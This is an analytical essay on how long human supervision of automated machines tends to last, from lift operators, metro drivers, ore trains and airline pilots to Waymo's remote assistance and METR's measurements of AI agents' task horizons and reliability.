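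Removing drivers from an existing line takes longer. Trains on Line 1 of the Paris Métro began driving themselves under a driver's supervision in 1972. The operator, RATP, later added platform doors at all 25 stations and began running trains without drivers in November 2011, after about 40 years of supervised operation. It finished the conversion about a year later, in December 2012, and moved the drivers to other work.

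The Victoria line still has a person in every cab. It has no platform doors, and its deep tunnels have no walkway beside the track, so passengers leaving a stranded train might have to climb down from the end and walk along the rails, guided by staff from the train. In 2012, London's mayor, Boris Johnson, promised driverless Underground trains within a decade. None has arrived, and the new trains for the Piccadilly line have cabs. Rebuilding the old lines for driverless trains would cost billions of pounds, and the drivers' unions oppose the change.

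Freight trains can run without drivers more easily than passenger trains because there are no passengers to evacuate. A mine in Labrador was running driverless ore trains on about 10 km of private track in the 1960s. The mining company Rio Tinto later wanted to do the same on its much larger network in Western Australia, where trains about 2.4 km long carry iron ore to the coast. Changing drivers meant stopping these trains and taking crews out to them by road.

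In February 2012, Rio Tinto announced that its first driverless train would run in 2014 and that it would finish the programme a year later. Trains began driving themselves with drivers on board in early 2017. The first delivery without a driver took place in July 2018, after the rail safety regulator gave its approval, and the company completed the programme that December.

| Rio Tinto's forecast | Time allowed | Time taken | Delay ratio |
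|---|---|---|---|
| First driverless train in 2014 | 2.9 years | 6.4 years | 2.2 |
| Whole programme finished in 2015 | 3.9 years | 6.9 years | 1.8 |

These ratios are close to the median of 2.0 for recent forecasts about road vehicles, even though driving a train on private track is a far easier task. The cost also rose from $518 million to $940 million. But the supervised stage on this network lasted less than two years.

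### Airliners

An American military transport crossed the Atlantic under automatic control in September 1947, including take-off and landing, with a crew on board. In June 1965, a British Trident made the first automatic touchdown on a passenger flight. Large airliners still carry two pilots, but automation did shrink the crew. A long-distance airliner of the 1940s could also need a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. By the 1980s, manufacturers were building large airliners for two pilots alone.

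Airbus and Dassault have argued for letting one pilot fly the cruise while the other rests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) was considering this for as early as 2027, according to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*. In January 2025 it postponed its decision to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). In its latest position, from June 2025, EASA concluded after a research project begun in 2021 that with present cockpits, safety equal to that of two pilots "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" (AIN, 2025, *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*).

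This finding was about evidence, and EU law already requires at least two pilots on large commercial aeroplanes. EASA was mostly concerned about leaving one pilot alone while the other rests. The lone pilot could fall ill or asleep unnoticed, would have nobody to check their actions and would still need to use the toilet. The resting pilot might be too groggy to help straight after waking. EASA now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that monitors the crew and lightens their work, and to prove its value over years of flights with two pilots before it might replace one of them.

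For 40 years, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let some Cessna Citation business jets fly with a single pilot under an exemption. It withdrew the exemption in September 2026, which affected about 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026). The FAA cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the exemption's conditions, according to *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026). The case was about crew size, not new automation, but it shows that a regulator can put an operator back.

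Transport unions want at least two pilots at every stage of every flight. ITF's *Safety Starts With 2* calls any reduction "cost-cutting sold as innovation". The unions have jobs to protect, but EASA concluded from its own research something similar about current cockpits.

### Fighter aircraft

In a defence review of April 1957, the British minister Duncan Sandys predicted that missiles would replace piloted fighters in due course, and that the Royal Air Force (RAF) was unlikely to need any fighter more advanced than the one that became the Lightning. The RAF later bought the Phantom, the Tornado and the Typhoon, all piloted. The forecast has no delay ratio because the review gave no year, but the RAF was still flying piloted fighters 69 years later.

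The review was right that missiles could shoot down bombers, but the planners had defined a fighter's job too narrowly. A fighter also has to fly alongside an airliner that has stopped answering its radio and find out what is wrong, which a missile can't do.

Later forecasts were no better. The US defence act that set a goal for unmanned ground vehicles also set a goal for a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010, but crews still flew every American bomber that year. In 2015 the US Navy secretary, Ray Mabus, said that the F-35 would almost certainly be the last piloted strike fighter the Navy bought. The Navy has since worked on a piloted successor, and his forecast will be wrong if the Navy buys any.

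In 2023, software flew a modified F-16 in practice dogfights against one flown by a human. Safety pilots were on board the modified jet but did not have to take over. Uncrewed fighters built for the US Air Force first flew in 2025, but the Air Force plans to fly them alongside piloted jets.

### Chess

Chess shows more directly how long a person can improve on a machine's decisions, because nobody's job depends on who chooses the moves. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The following year Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a chess program. In 2005, two American amateurs using three computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and computers, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also used chess programs. In his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill in managing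 their machines.

It is harder to say when teams of humans and engines lost this advantage. The technology writer Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* in 2014 that such teams had won more games than engines alone in a tournament that year. In December 2017, the AI company DeepMind announced that its program AlphaZero had played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, without losing any. By then people could rarely improve on a good engine's choice. The advantage therefore probably ended between 2014 and about 2018, 17 to 21 years after Deep Blue's victory, even though there was no law, union or danger to delay the change.

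### One occupation out of 271

In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), the economist James Bessen looked at what had happened by 2010 to the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census. He could attribute the disappearance of only one, the lift operator, largely to automation. Others disappeared for different reasons, such as boarding-house keepers, who lost their trade when people stopped living in boarding houses. According to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*, 32 occupations were lost to falling demand and five to obsolete technology.

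The count is good evidence that machines seldom take over every task in an occupation everywhere in a country. Bessen notes that in 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne classed 37 occupations, including accountants and couriers, as fully automatable with the technology of the time. None had been fully automated three years later, but lifts and telephones took much longer than that to automate.

Bessen's count of occupations is a poor measure of how many tasks machines took over. During the 19th century, machines took over 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers rose because cloth became cheaper and people bought much more of it. An occupation counts as surviving even if only a small part of it is left, so telephone operators are included among the survivors although machines now connect almost every call.

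For the same reason, the base rate of 1 in 271 suits forecasts of whether automation will eliminate an occupation nationwide within 60 years, but not most forecasts of full autonomy. Restricted service can come long before an occupation disappears. Waymo's taxis have reached it, while most taxi drivers still have their jobs.

### What separates the two groups

The length of the wait depends heavily on which event marks its start. Each wait in the table starts when a machine first did the main part of the job, even if the setting was easier or a person was watching.

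| Case | Machine first did the work | Operator gone | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts | 1890s, in houses | 1970s, with a few exceptions | About 80 |
| Lifts in busy offices | 1950 | 1970s, with a few exceptions | About 25 |
| US telephone exchanges | 1892 | 1978 | 86 |
| Paris Métro Line 1 | 1972 | 2012 | 40 |
| Ore trains | 1960s, on a short line in Labrador | 2018, on Rio Tinto's Australian network | About 55 |
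| Chess | 1997 | About 2014–2018, when human help stopped being useful | 17–21 |
| Airliners | 1965, landing only | Two pilots remain | At least 61 |
| Victoria line | 1968 | One person remains | At least 58 |
| Fighter aircraft | 2023, in a trial | Pilots remain | At least 3 |

Airliners and the Victoria line have kept their operators for decades despite automation, which is only weak evidence that they will always keep them. Lifts also kept their operators for decades before most were removed. In 1950, nearly 60 years after push buttons arrived, the United States had more lift operators than in 1940.

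A closed track or shaft makes automation much easier because little unexpected happens there. It isn't enough, though, since the Victoria line runs in a tunnel and still has drivers. Whether the machine can stop safely matters at least as much. A lift or an ore train can stop and wait for help, but an airliner has to keep flying until a pilot or an automatic system lands it.

The more passengers each operator serves, the less money automation saves per passenger. Suppose, with invented wages, that a driver costs $60 an hour and a pilot $200. A taxi driver who carries two passengers an hour costs each of them $30. Two pilots cost each of 180 passengers about $2.20 an hour, and the driver of a metro train with 600 people on board costs each of them 10 cents an hour. Airlines and metros therefore have less reason than taxi companies to risk safety to save on wages. AT&T wanted to replace telephone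 operators even though a busy one could connect 200 to 300 calls an hour, because its growing network needed operators faster than the company could hire them.

Labour relations can speed up or delay the removal of operators. The New York strike made attendants look like a liability, while unions have helped to keep people in cockpits and train cabs. Regulators tend to wait for evidence. Rio Tinto's regulator approved driverless trains after more than a year of supervised running, and EASA has asked for similar experience before it will consider removing a pilot.

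| Case | Closed track or shaft | If the machine fails | Served by one operator | Labour relations and law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator removed** | | | | |
| Lifts | Yes | Passengers wait | One carload at a time | Strike encouraged automation |
| Telephone exchanges | Yes, fixed wires | Calls don't connect | 200–300 calls an hour | Shortage of operators; regulators controlled prices |
| Paris Métro Line 1 | Yes, with platform doors | Passengers wait | Hundreds of passengers | Drivers moved to other work |
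| Ore trains | Mostly, with some level crossings | Ore arrives late, or a train derails | No passengers | Regulator approved in 2018 |
| **Operator stayed** | | | | |
| Victoria line | Yes, without platform doors | Passengers may have to walk along the track | Hundreds of passengers | Unions oppose removal |
| Airliners | No | Possible crash | About 90 passengers per pilot | EU law requires two pilots; unions campaign to keep them |
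| Fighter aircraft | No | Lost aircraft or an attack on the wrong target | No passengers | US policy requires human judgement over the use of force |

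## How to judge whether supervised autonomy will last

Supervised autonomy tends to last where a machine cannot safely stop, as with an airliner, or where people want to make the decisions themselves, as with a Mars rover. If a machine can stop and alert a supervisor, as a robotaxi can, one person can look after more and more machines. How long an arrangement has lasted is a poor guide to whether it will continue, because lifts and metro lines had operators for decades before losing them.

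### Three views of supervision

David Mindell thinks full autonomy is a myth. He argues that automation moves people to other places in the system, for example from a submersible to a control room on the ship, rather than removing them. In 2015 he told MIT News that full autonomy had "proven to be a loser of an approach" in other fields, and that there were 40 years of examples. He told IEEE Spectrum that his book covers 30 to 40 cases and that human judgement had tempered autonomy in every one. He says this is because full autonomy requires engineers to understand the job and its surroundings completely before the trip begins, while people on the spot keep noticing things that nobody foresaw. He also denies that the most automated machine is the most advanced, and says Soviet spacecraft were more automated than NASA's mainly because Soviet computers were worse.

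On the transition view, supervision is an unstable stage because people are bad at supervising a machine that almost never fails. Its owner should therefore remove the supervisors once the machine is reliable enough. Google adopted this view after a 2012 trial, and Waymo now holds a stronger version. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls improving a driver-assistance system until it is fully autonomous "a false summit", and argues that only a purpose-built system can reach full autonomy. Tesla's record counts against the stronger version, because its taxis now carry passengers with no employee on board in eight metropolitan areas, using software developed from the driver assistance it sells to customers.

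On the middle view, people stay but each looks after more machines. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, wants people to treat the "human–AV partnership" as normal (Miller, 2026). Waymo told Senator Markey in a February 2026 letter that requests for help per mile have fallen materially, and that it expects this to continue and will adjust its staffing.

### How Mindell's argument has held up

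Mindell's general claim is hard to refute because almost every machine has a person somewhere in its network, even if, as with an automatic lift, it is only a repair company. He made a more specific prediction about cars. He expected fully driverless vehicles in niches such as Disney World, college campuses and military bases, and thought they would not be the most successful kind. Waymo makes half a million trips a week on ordinary streets, well outside those niches. He was therefore wrong, by the test of restricted service, about where driverless cars would work, though he was right that people would remain involved.

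He also asked who had demonstrated a fully autonomous car that was safer. According to Waymo's letter, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death over their first 127 million miles without a driver than human drivers in the same areas. That is strong evidence against keeping a person at the wheel. But remote staff were on call throughout those miles, so the figure doesn't measure how safe the cars would be without them.

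Many of Mindell's examples come from exploration, where human decisions are part of the purpose. A scientist in the control room of the undersea robot Jason wants to see the seabed and choose where to look next, while a taxi passenger only wants to arrive. His examples are therefore better evidence about research vehicles than about taxis, lifts or ore trains.

His observation that people move elsewhere does fit robotaxis. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) reports research finding that robotaxis redistribute work across other roles. Waymo says it brings hundreds of jobs to each city, including mechanics, electricians and cleaners. These workers don't supervise the cars, though, so counting them would hide any fall in the number of supervisors.

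### Why people supervise badly

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate the parts they understand and leave the operator to do the rest and monitor the machine. She was writing about industrial plants, where operators have to step in when a process goes wrong. By then they may be out of practice and may not know what the process has been doing for the past few minutes. A more reliable machine gives its operator less practice, so she argued that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

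The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 fits her account. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, stalled an aircraft that could still fly. All 228 people on board died.

People's attention fades even when the task is easy. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a dial in small steps and press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed roughly 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter in the second. Those jumps came many times an hour, while the supervisor of a good self-driving car may wait weeks for something to go wrong.

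Google also found that some people stopped watching the road when the car drove itself. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes a trial in autumn 2012 in which employees from outside the self-driving team used self-driving Lexus cars for the freeway part of their commute. They promised to watch the road the whole time and knew they were being filmed. One turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. Another fell asleep at about 55 mph, according to Business Insider, and Google shut the project down in 2013. The Drive quotes John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, telling reporters that drivers found it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness".

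Waymo's account cites two studies of how long a handover takes. Drivers in one needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely. In the other, by the US road safety regulator, some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert. At 65 mph, a car covers almost a third of a mile in that time:

65 miles ÷ 3,600 seconds × 17 seconds ≈ 0.31 miles

Professional supervisors stop paying attention too. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while its safety driver was looking at a phone.

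### The retreat from Level 3 cars

A Level 3 car is meant to relieve the driver of the dull task of supervising it until it signals the driver to take over. BMW and Mercedes-Benz both sold such systems in Germany but gave them up in early 2026. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) describes what BMW chose instead.

| BMW system | What the driver does | Top speed | Price |
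|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Pilot (Level 3), introduced in 2024 | May look away, but must take over on request | 60 km/h | €6,000 |
| Motorway Assistant (Level 2), its replacement | Watches the road, with hands off the wheel | 130 km/h | €1,450 in the iX3, as part of a package |

The Level 3 system worked on motorways only in slow traffic, and according to BMWBlog it did not work in rain, in construction zones or below 3°C. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable, but that BMW would pursue it if a viable business emerged (S&P Global, 2026). TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) says that BMW had managed the handover problem without solving it.

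The transition view correctly predicted that this arrangement would be unstable, but BMW and Mercedes returned to closer supervision instead of advancing to full autonomy. Price and tight operating limits seem to explain the decision better than any failure of drivers to take over. Other carmakers are still pursuing Level 3. Volkswagen has begun tests in Hefei, China, and aims to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). GM plans to introduce its system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*).

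### Why supervision can last

Rare cases are expensive to automate. Engineers can collect millions of examples of an ordinary left turn but very few of a police officer waving traffic around a burst water main. If the machine can wait for help, having a person handle each rare case may be cheaper than writing and testing software for all of them. Waymo argues that engineers may not learn about some of these cases while a person is in the car, because people "unconsciously smooth over" the difficulty. A good record under supervision can therefore make a machine look readier than it is.

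Liability also gives companies a reason to keep a supervisor. Customers who use Tesla's supervised software remain legally responsible for the car, as Lambert (2026) notes in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*. A carmaker that tells drivers to stop watching is likely to take on much of that responsibility, so it may prefer to sell the software as supervised long after it stops needing much supervision.

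The third reason is that help from a distance can be very cheap, provided machines seldom ask for it.

### How remote assistance works

Waymo's letter to Markey describes what happens when one of its cars is unsure:

1. The car sends a request. It may do this even when it could carry on confidently without an answer.
2. Software assigns the request to a free agent with the right training. Agents don't watch particular cars.
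3. The agent looks at the situation and answers a question or suggests a path.
4. Meanwhile, the car keeps working on the problem. It resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.
5. If advice arrives, the car checks it against what its sensors show and may follow, delay or reject it.
6. The agent goes back to the pool to wait for another request.

Waymo's remote agents answer within seconds on average. The signal typically takes 150 milliseconds each way from the company's US centres and 250 from the Philippines, where about half the agents work. A specialist team in the United States handles collisions, police and towing.

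The car can fail to catch bad advice from a remote agent. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites a federal investigation involving a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave the car incorrect information. The document also reports that Tesla's remote staff can teleoperate a car, driving it themselves at up to 10 mph.

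All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their vehicles get help, and Waymo said only that its rate was falling. Waymo's latest staffing figure, about 70 agents for 3,000 vehicles, dates from February 2026.

The number of people a fleet needs depends on how often its vehicles ask and how long each answer takes:

people busy = vehicles × requests per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

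Both rows below are illustrative and don't describe a real company.

| Vehicles | Requests per vehicle per hour | Minutes per request | People busy on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.5 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1 | 333 |

With the same fleet, one person can look after about 60 cars on the quiet day and three on the bad day.

A company needs some spare staff even on a quiet day, because requests bunch up by chance. If requests arrive independently, the number of people needed varies around its average by about the square root of that average. For an average of 17, the square root is about 4, so 25 people, the average plus twice that variation, would nearly always be enough. A fleet ten times as large would need about 167 people on average and 26 spare, which is a much smaller reserve in proportion. Large fleets therefore need fewer people per car, as long as the requests are independent.

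Each further improvement in the cars frees fewer workers. Cutting requests from 2 an hour to 0.2 would reduce the average number of busy workers from 17 to fewer than 2. Another tenfold cut would free fewer than two more, so a company could reasonably stop at 0.2 and keep a few people on call indefinitely.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from an agent that it is safe to go, and during the power cut they were left waiting at intersections for replies. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

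According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities commission, some lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed down. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it in most areas the next day.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the state's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority seems to have confused stops with vehicles when it described more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

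SFCTA's account of a March 2026 hearing describes the effects of the delays. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Waymo vehicles held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters responding to two fires.

In the illustrative fleet of 1,000 cars, 25 people would be plenty on the quiet day. If every car then began to need help 20 times an hour, or once every three minutes, and each request took a minute to answer, those 25 people could answer 25 requests a minute. Each car would get help only about once every 40 minutes, so nearly the whole fleet would be stopped, waiting for an answer.

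Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the robotaxi failures during the power cut looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The distinction matters less to a forecaster, because supervised autonomy depends on people as well as software. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so remote agents who handle each car separately may struggle to clear a jam. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In an earthquake, cars could lose their connection to remote agents when they most need help.

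Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power, so that they request help less often. This fits the middle view, because Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the need for people. But that remedy deals with dark traffic lights, and in the next emergency every car may need help at once for a different reason. At the hearing, Waymo would not say when it would increase its capacity to respond.

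### Five tests for a supervised machine

These tests help to judge whether supervision is likely to last in a particular case.

| Test | Supervision is likely to last if | Supervision is likely to thin out or end if |
|---|---|---|
| How many machines does each supervisor look after? | The number has stopped rising | The number keeps rising |
| Does someone watch constantly or help on request? | The machine can't tell when it needs help | The machine asks when it needs help |
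| What happens if the link or the supervisor fails? | People may get hurt | The machine stops safely or finishes the job |
| Who is liable for a mistake? | The supervisor | The company that runs the machines |
| How much would removing the last person save? | Little compared with the risk | A lot |

The link test should probably carry the most weight, because favourable answers to the other questions hardly matter if a machine becomes dangerous within a minute of losing its supervisor. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) claims that Aurora's driverless trucks pass the test because a truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers its request. San Francisco showed that the test also has to cover many machines failing together, since hundreds of stopped cars can block a city even if one is only a nuisance.

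The number of machines per supervisor is easy to inflate. Waymo's 3,000 vehicles include those that are charging or parked, so each agent looks after fewer than 43 cars in traffic. That ratio also leaves out the crews who rescue stuck cars. The best measure compares people on duty with machines at work, both on average and at the busiest hour.

### The tests applied to robotaxis, Mars rovers and airliners

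| Test | Robotaxis | Mars rovers | Airliners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines per supervisor | From one per safety driver to about 43 per remote agent at Waymo | Dozens of people for one rover | One aircraft for two pilots |
| Watching or help on request | On request | People plan ahead and check the results | Constant watching |
| If the link or supervisor fails | Car stops, possibly in traffic | Rover stops and waits | Aircraft flies on but may not be able to land |
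| Who answers for a mistake | Mostly the company | NASA | The airline, with the captain responsible for the flight |
| Saving from removing the last person | About $1.40 a ride | Some salaries, at the price of scientific choice | About $1 per passenger per hour |
| View it favours | Middle view | Mindell's | Mindell's, so far |

The saving for robotaxis is the cost of Waymo's remote staff, roughly estimated earlier at $30 million a year, spread over 400,000 rides a week. For airliners, it is the cost of one pilot, at a made-up rate of $200 an hour, spread over 180 passengers.

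The evidence from robotaxis supports the middle view. Replacing drivers with remote agents already saved most of the labour, so companies have much less reason to remove the agents. The number of cars per remote operator has also risen in China, where regulators long required about one operator for every three cars. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* reports that regulators have since loosened the rule, and that the robotaxi company Pony.ai has reached about 20 cars per operator and is aiming for 30. The evidence of a trend at Waymo is weaker because it rests on one staffing figure and the company's own statement that requests are falling. If Waymo still had about 43 cars per agent with a much larger fleet, Mindell's view would look stronger. A company that ran a whole city with nobody on call would support the transition view.

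Mars rovers support Mindell's view, even though they easily pass the link test. Perseverance already does most of its own steering, and its planning team has shrunk, so people supervise its driving less. But the remaining team still decides which rocks matter and which risks are worth taking, and those decisions are the reason for sending a rover. Mindell calls the rovers "more like programmable, mobile laboratories than scientists", according to MIT News. The scientists might keep choosing the rocks even if software could choose them well.

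The case of airliners supports Mindell's view for a different reason. The shrinking of crews to two pilots seemed to fit the middle view, but crews have not shrunk further since the 1980s. A pilot on the ground is a poor substitute for one on board, because nobody could land the aircraft if the link failed. Garmin's Autoland system can already land some small aircraft if the pilot is incapacitated. If large airliners could land themselves from anywhere on their route, they would come much closer to passing the link test. Even then, an airline would save very little by removing the last pilot on board.

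## Whether the record of machines applies to AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with limited human input. The record of machines is a good guide to forecasts about agents when their mistakes are serious and hard to notice or undo, as when an agent pays out money. It is a poor guide when people can easily check the result and run the task again, as with much programming. Forecasts of how well AI models would do on tests have also tended to be wrong in the opposite direction, with results coming sooner than predicted.

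### The argument from self-driving cars

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, led Tesla's work on self-driving software from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this would be the decade of agents rather than the year of agents. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, notes that by "agent" Karpathy meant something like an employee or intern, which is a higher standard than a program that uses tools.

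Karpathy's reason was reliability. A system that works 90% of the time has one "nine", one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. According to Ojha's *Building Ghosts, Not Summoning God*, Karpathy holds that each further nine takes about as much work as the last, and he expects this to be true of agents too. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there.

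The rule would explain why demonstrations mislead forecasters. Over 1,000 attempts, the first nine of reliability cuts the failures from 1,000 to 100, the second to 10 and the third to 1. If each nine takes two years, an onlooker sees 900 failures disappear in the first two years and only 9 failures disappear in the last two, although the engineers worked just as hard.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate progress in AI methods from product development and adoption, and expect adoption to take decades in most fields. According to Prospect, their evidence includes hospital systems for predicting sepsis, which often failed in real use, and the unusual situations that delayed self-driving cars. In a later guide to the essay, according to daily.dev's summary, they argue that integrating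 AI tools takes time even though anyone can access them instantly.

Karpathy's own habits changed faster than one might expect from his forecast. In January 2026, he wrote that within weeks he had gone from doing about 80% of his programming by hand to leaving about 80% to agents, though he still watched them closely on code he cared about. Kapoor commented in November 2026 on new tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He was not surprised that models still fell short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

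Recent tests on real work partly support them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own research. The company's agents completed 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models.

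### How reliability depends on the length of a task

METR measures how hard a task is by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it should complete half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it should complete four times in five. Neither horizon measures how long an agent can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

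Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons for models released up to April 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4 |
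| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 6 |

The last row is very uncertain, with a 95% range of 8.5 to 55 hours for the 50% horizon, because only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

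The two horizons come from one curve. METR (2026) gives the formula for the task length at any success rate *p*:

task length = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Mythos Preview, the two published horizons imply that 1/*β* is about 1.24. The same curve then gives these lengths:

| Success rate | Task length |
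|---|---|
| 50% | 17.4 hours |
| 80% | 3.1 hours |
| 90% | 1.1 hours |
| 99% | 3.4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 12 seconds |

METR publishes only the first two rows. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones, so the last three rows are extrapolations. They are probably rough, because the curve doesn't account for models sometimes failing tasks that should be very easy.

If the curve keeps its shape, adding a nine on tasks of the same length requires a 50% horizon about 18 times as long. METR's data put the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, so each nine would take roughly a year and a half:

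log₂(18) × 129 days ≈ 538 days

Karpathy's rule therefore follows from METR's curve, provided the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate. The pace is also close to Tesla's two or three nines in five years, or one every 20 to 30 months. But the time per nine depends on the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons. When METR counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon almost doubled, which cut the ratio from 10 to about 4. A nine would take about 14 months with a ratio of 4 and nearly two years with a ratio of 10.

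If METR's estimates of human times were all too long or too short by the same factor, both horizons would move together and their ratio would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Random errors do affect the ratio. METR expects them to raise the 50% horizon of the most capable models and lower the 80% horizon, so the true ratio may be smaller and each nine may take less time. Doublings may also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

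Horizons on real work may be far shorter than on METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and can mostly be scored automatically. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used a general index of AI capabilities to estimate an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. This was 133 times the figure from OpenAI's internal work (implying about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam discusses the objection that some real requests are impossible. If a quarter had no solution, even a perfect agent would never reach 80%. The comparison is therefore better evidence that benchmarks overstate agents' abilities than of the size of the overstatement.

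### Errors over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, a single error ruins the task, and errors are independent. Its chance of completing 100 steps is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To finish 99% of such tasks, it would need to get 99.99% of the steps right, which is two more nines.

Checking each step can add those nines of reliability without a better model. In the table below, a checker reviews every step, the agent gets one retry if the checker finds an error, and the checker never rejects correct work.

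| Share of errors the check finds | Each step ends correctly | All 100 steps are correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 37% |
| Half | 99.5% | 60% |
| 90% | 99.89% | 90% |
| All | 99.99% | 99% |

Paul Christiano, who lost his bet on self-driving taxis, gave the best reason to doubt that AI agents will follow the path of cars. He argued in 2023 that people had drawn too broad a lesson from self-driving, because driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance, whereas software engineers can test their code and don't have to make a long series of snap judgements. But he also thought the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" was much bigger than test scores suggest, and expected this throughout machine learning.

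Retries help less if the agent repeats its mistakes. On tasks that took people 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate would be 50%. Five attempts at each task would then raise the share of tasks solved at least once to only 66%, because the agent would keep failing the same third. That share would be 97% if every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success.

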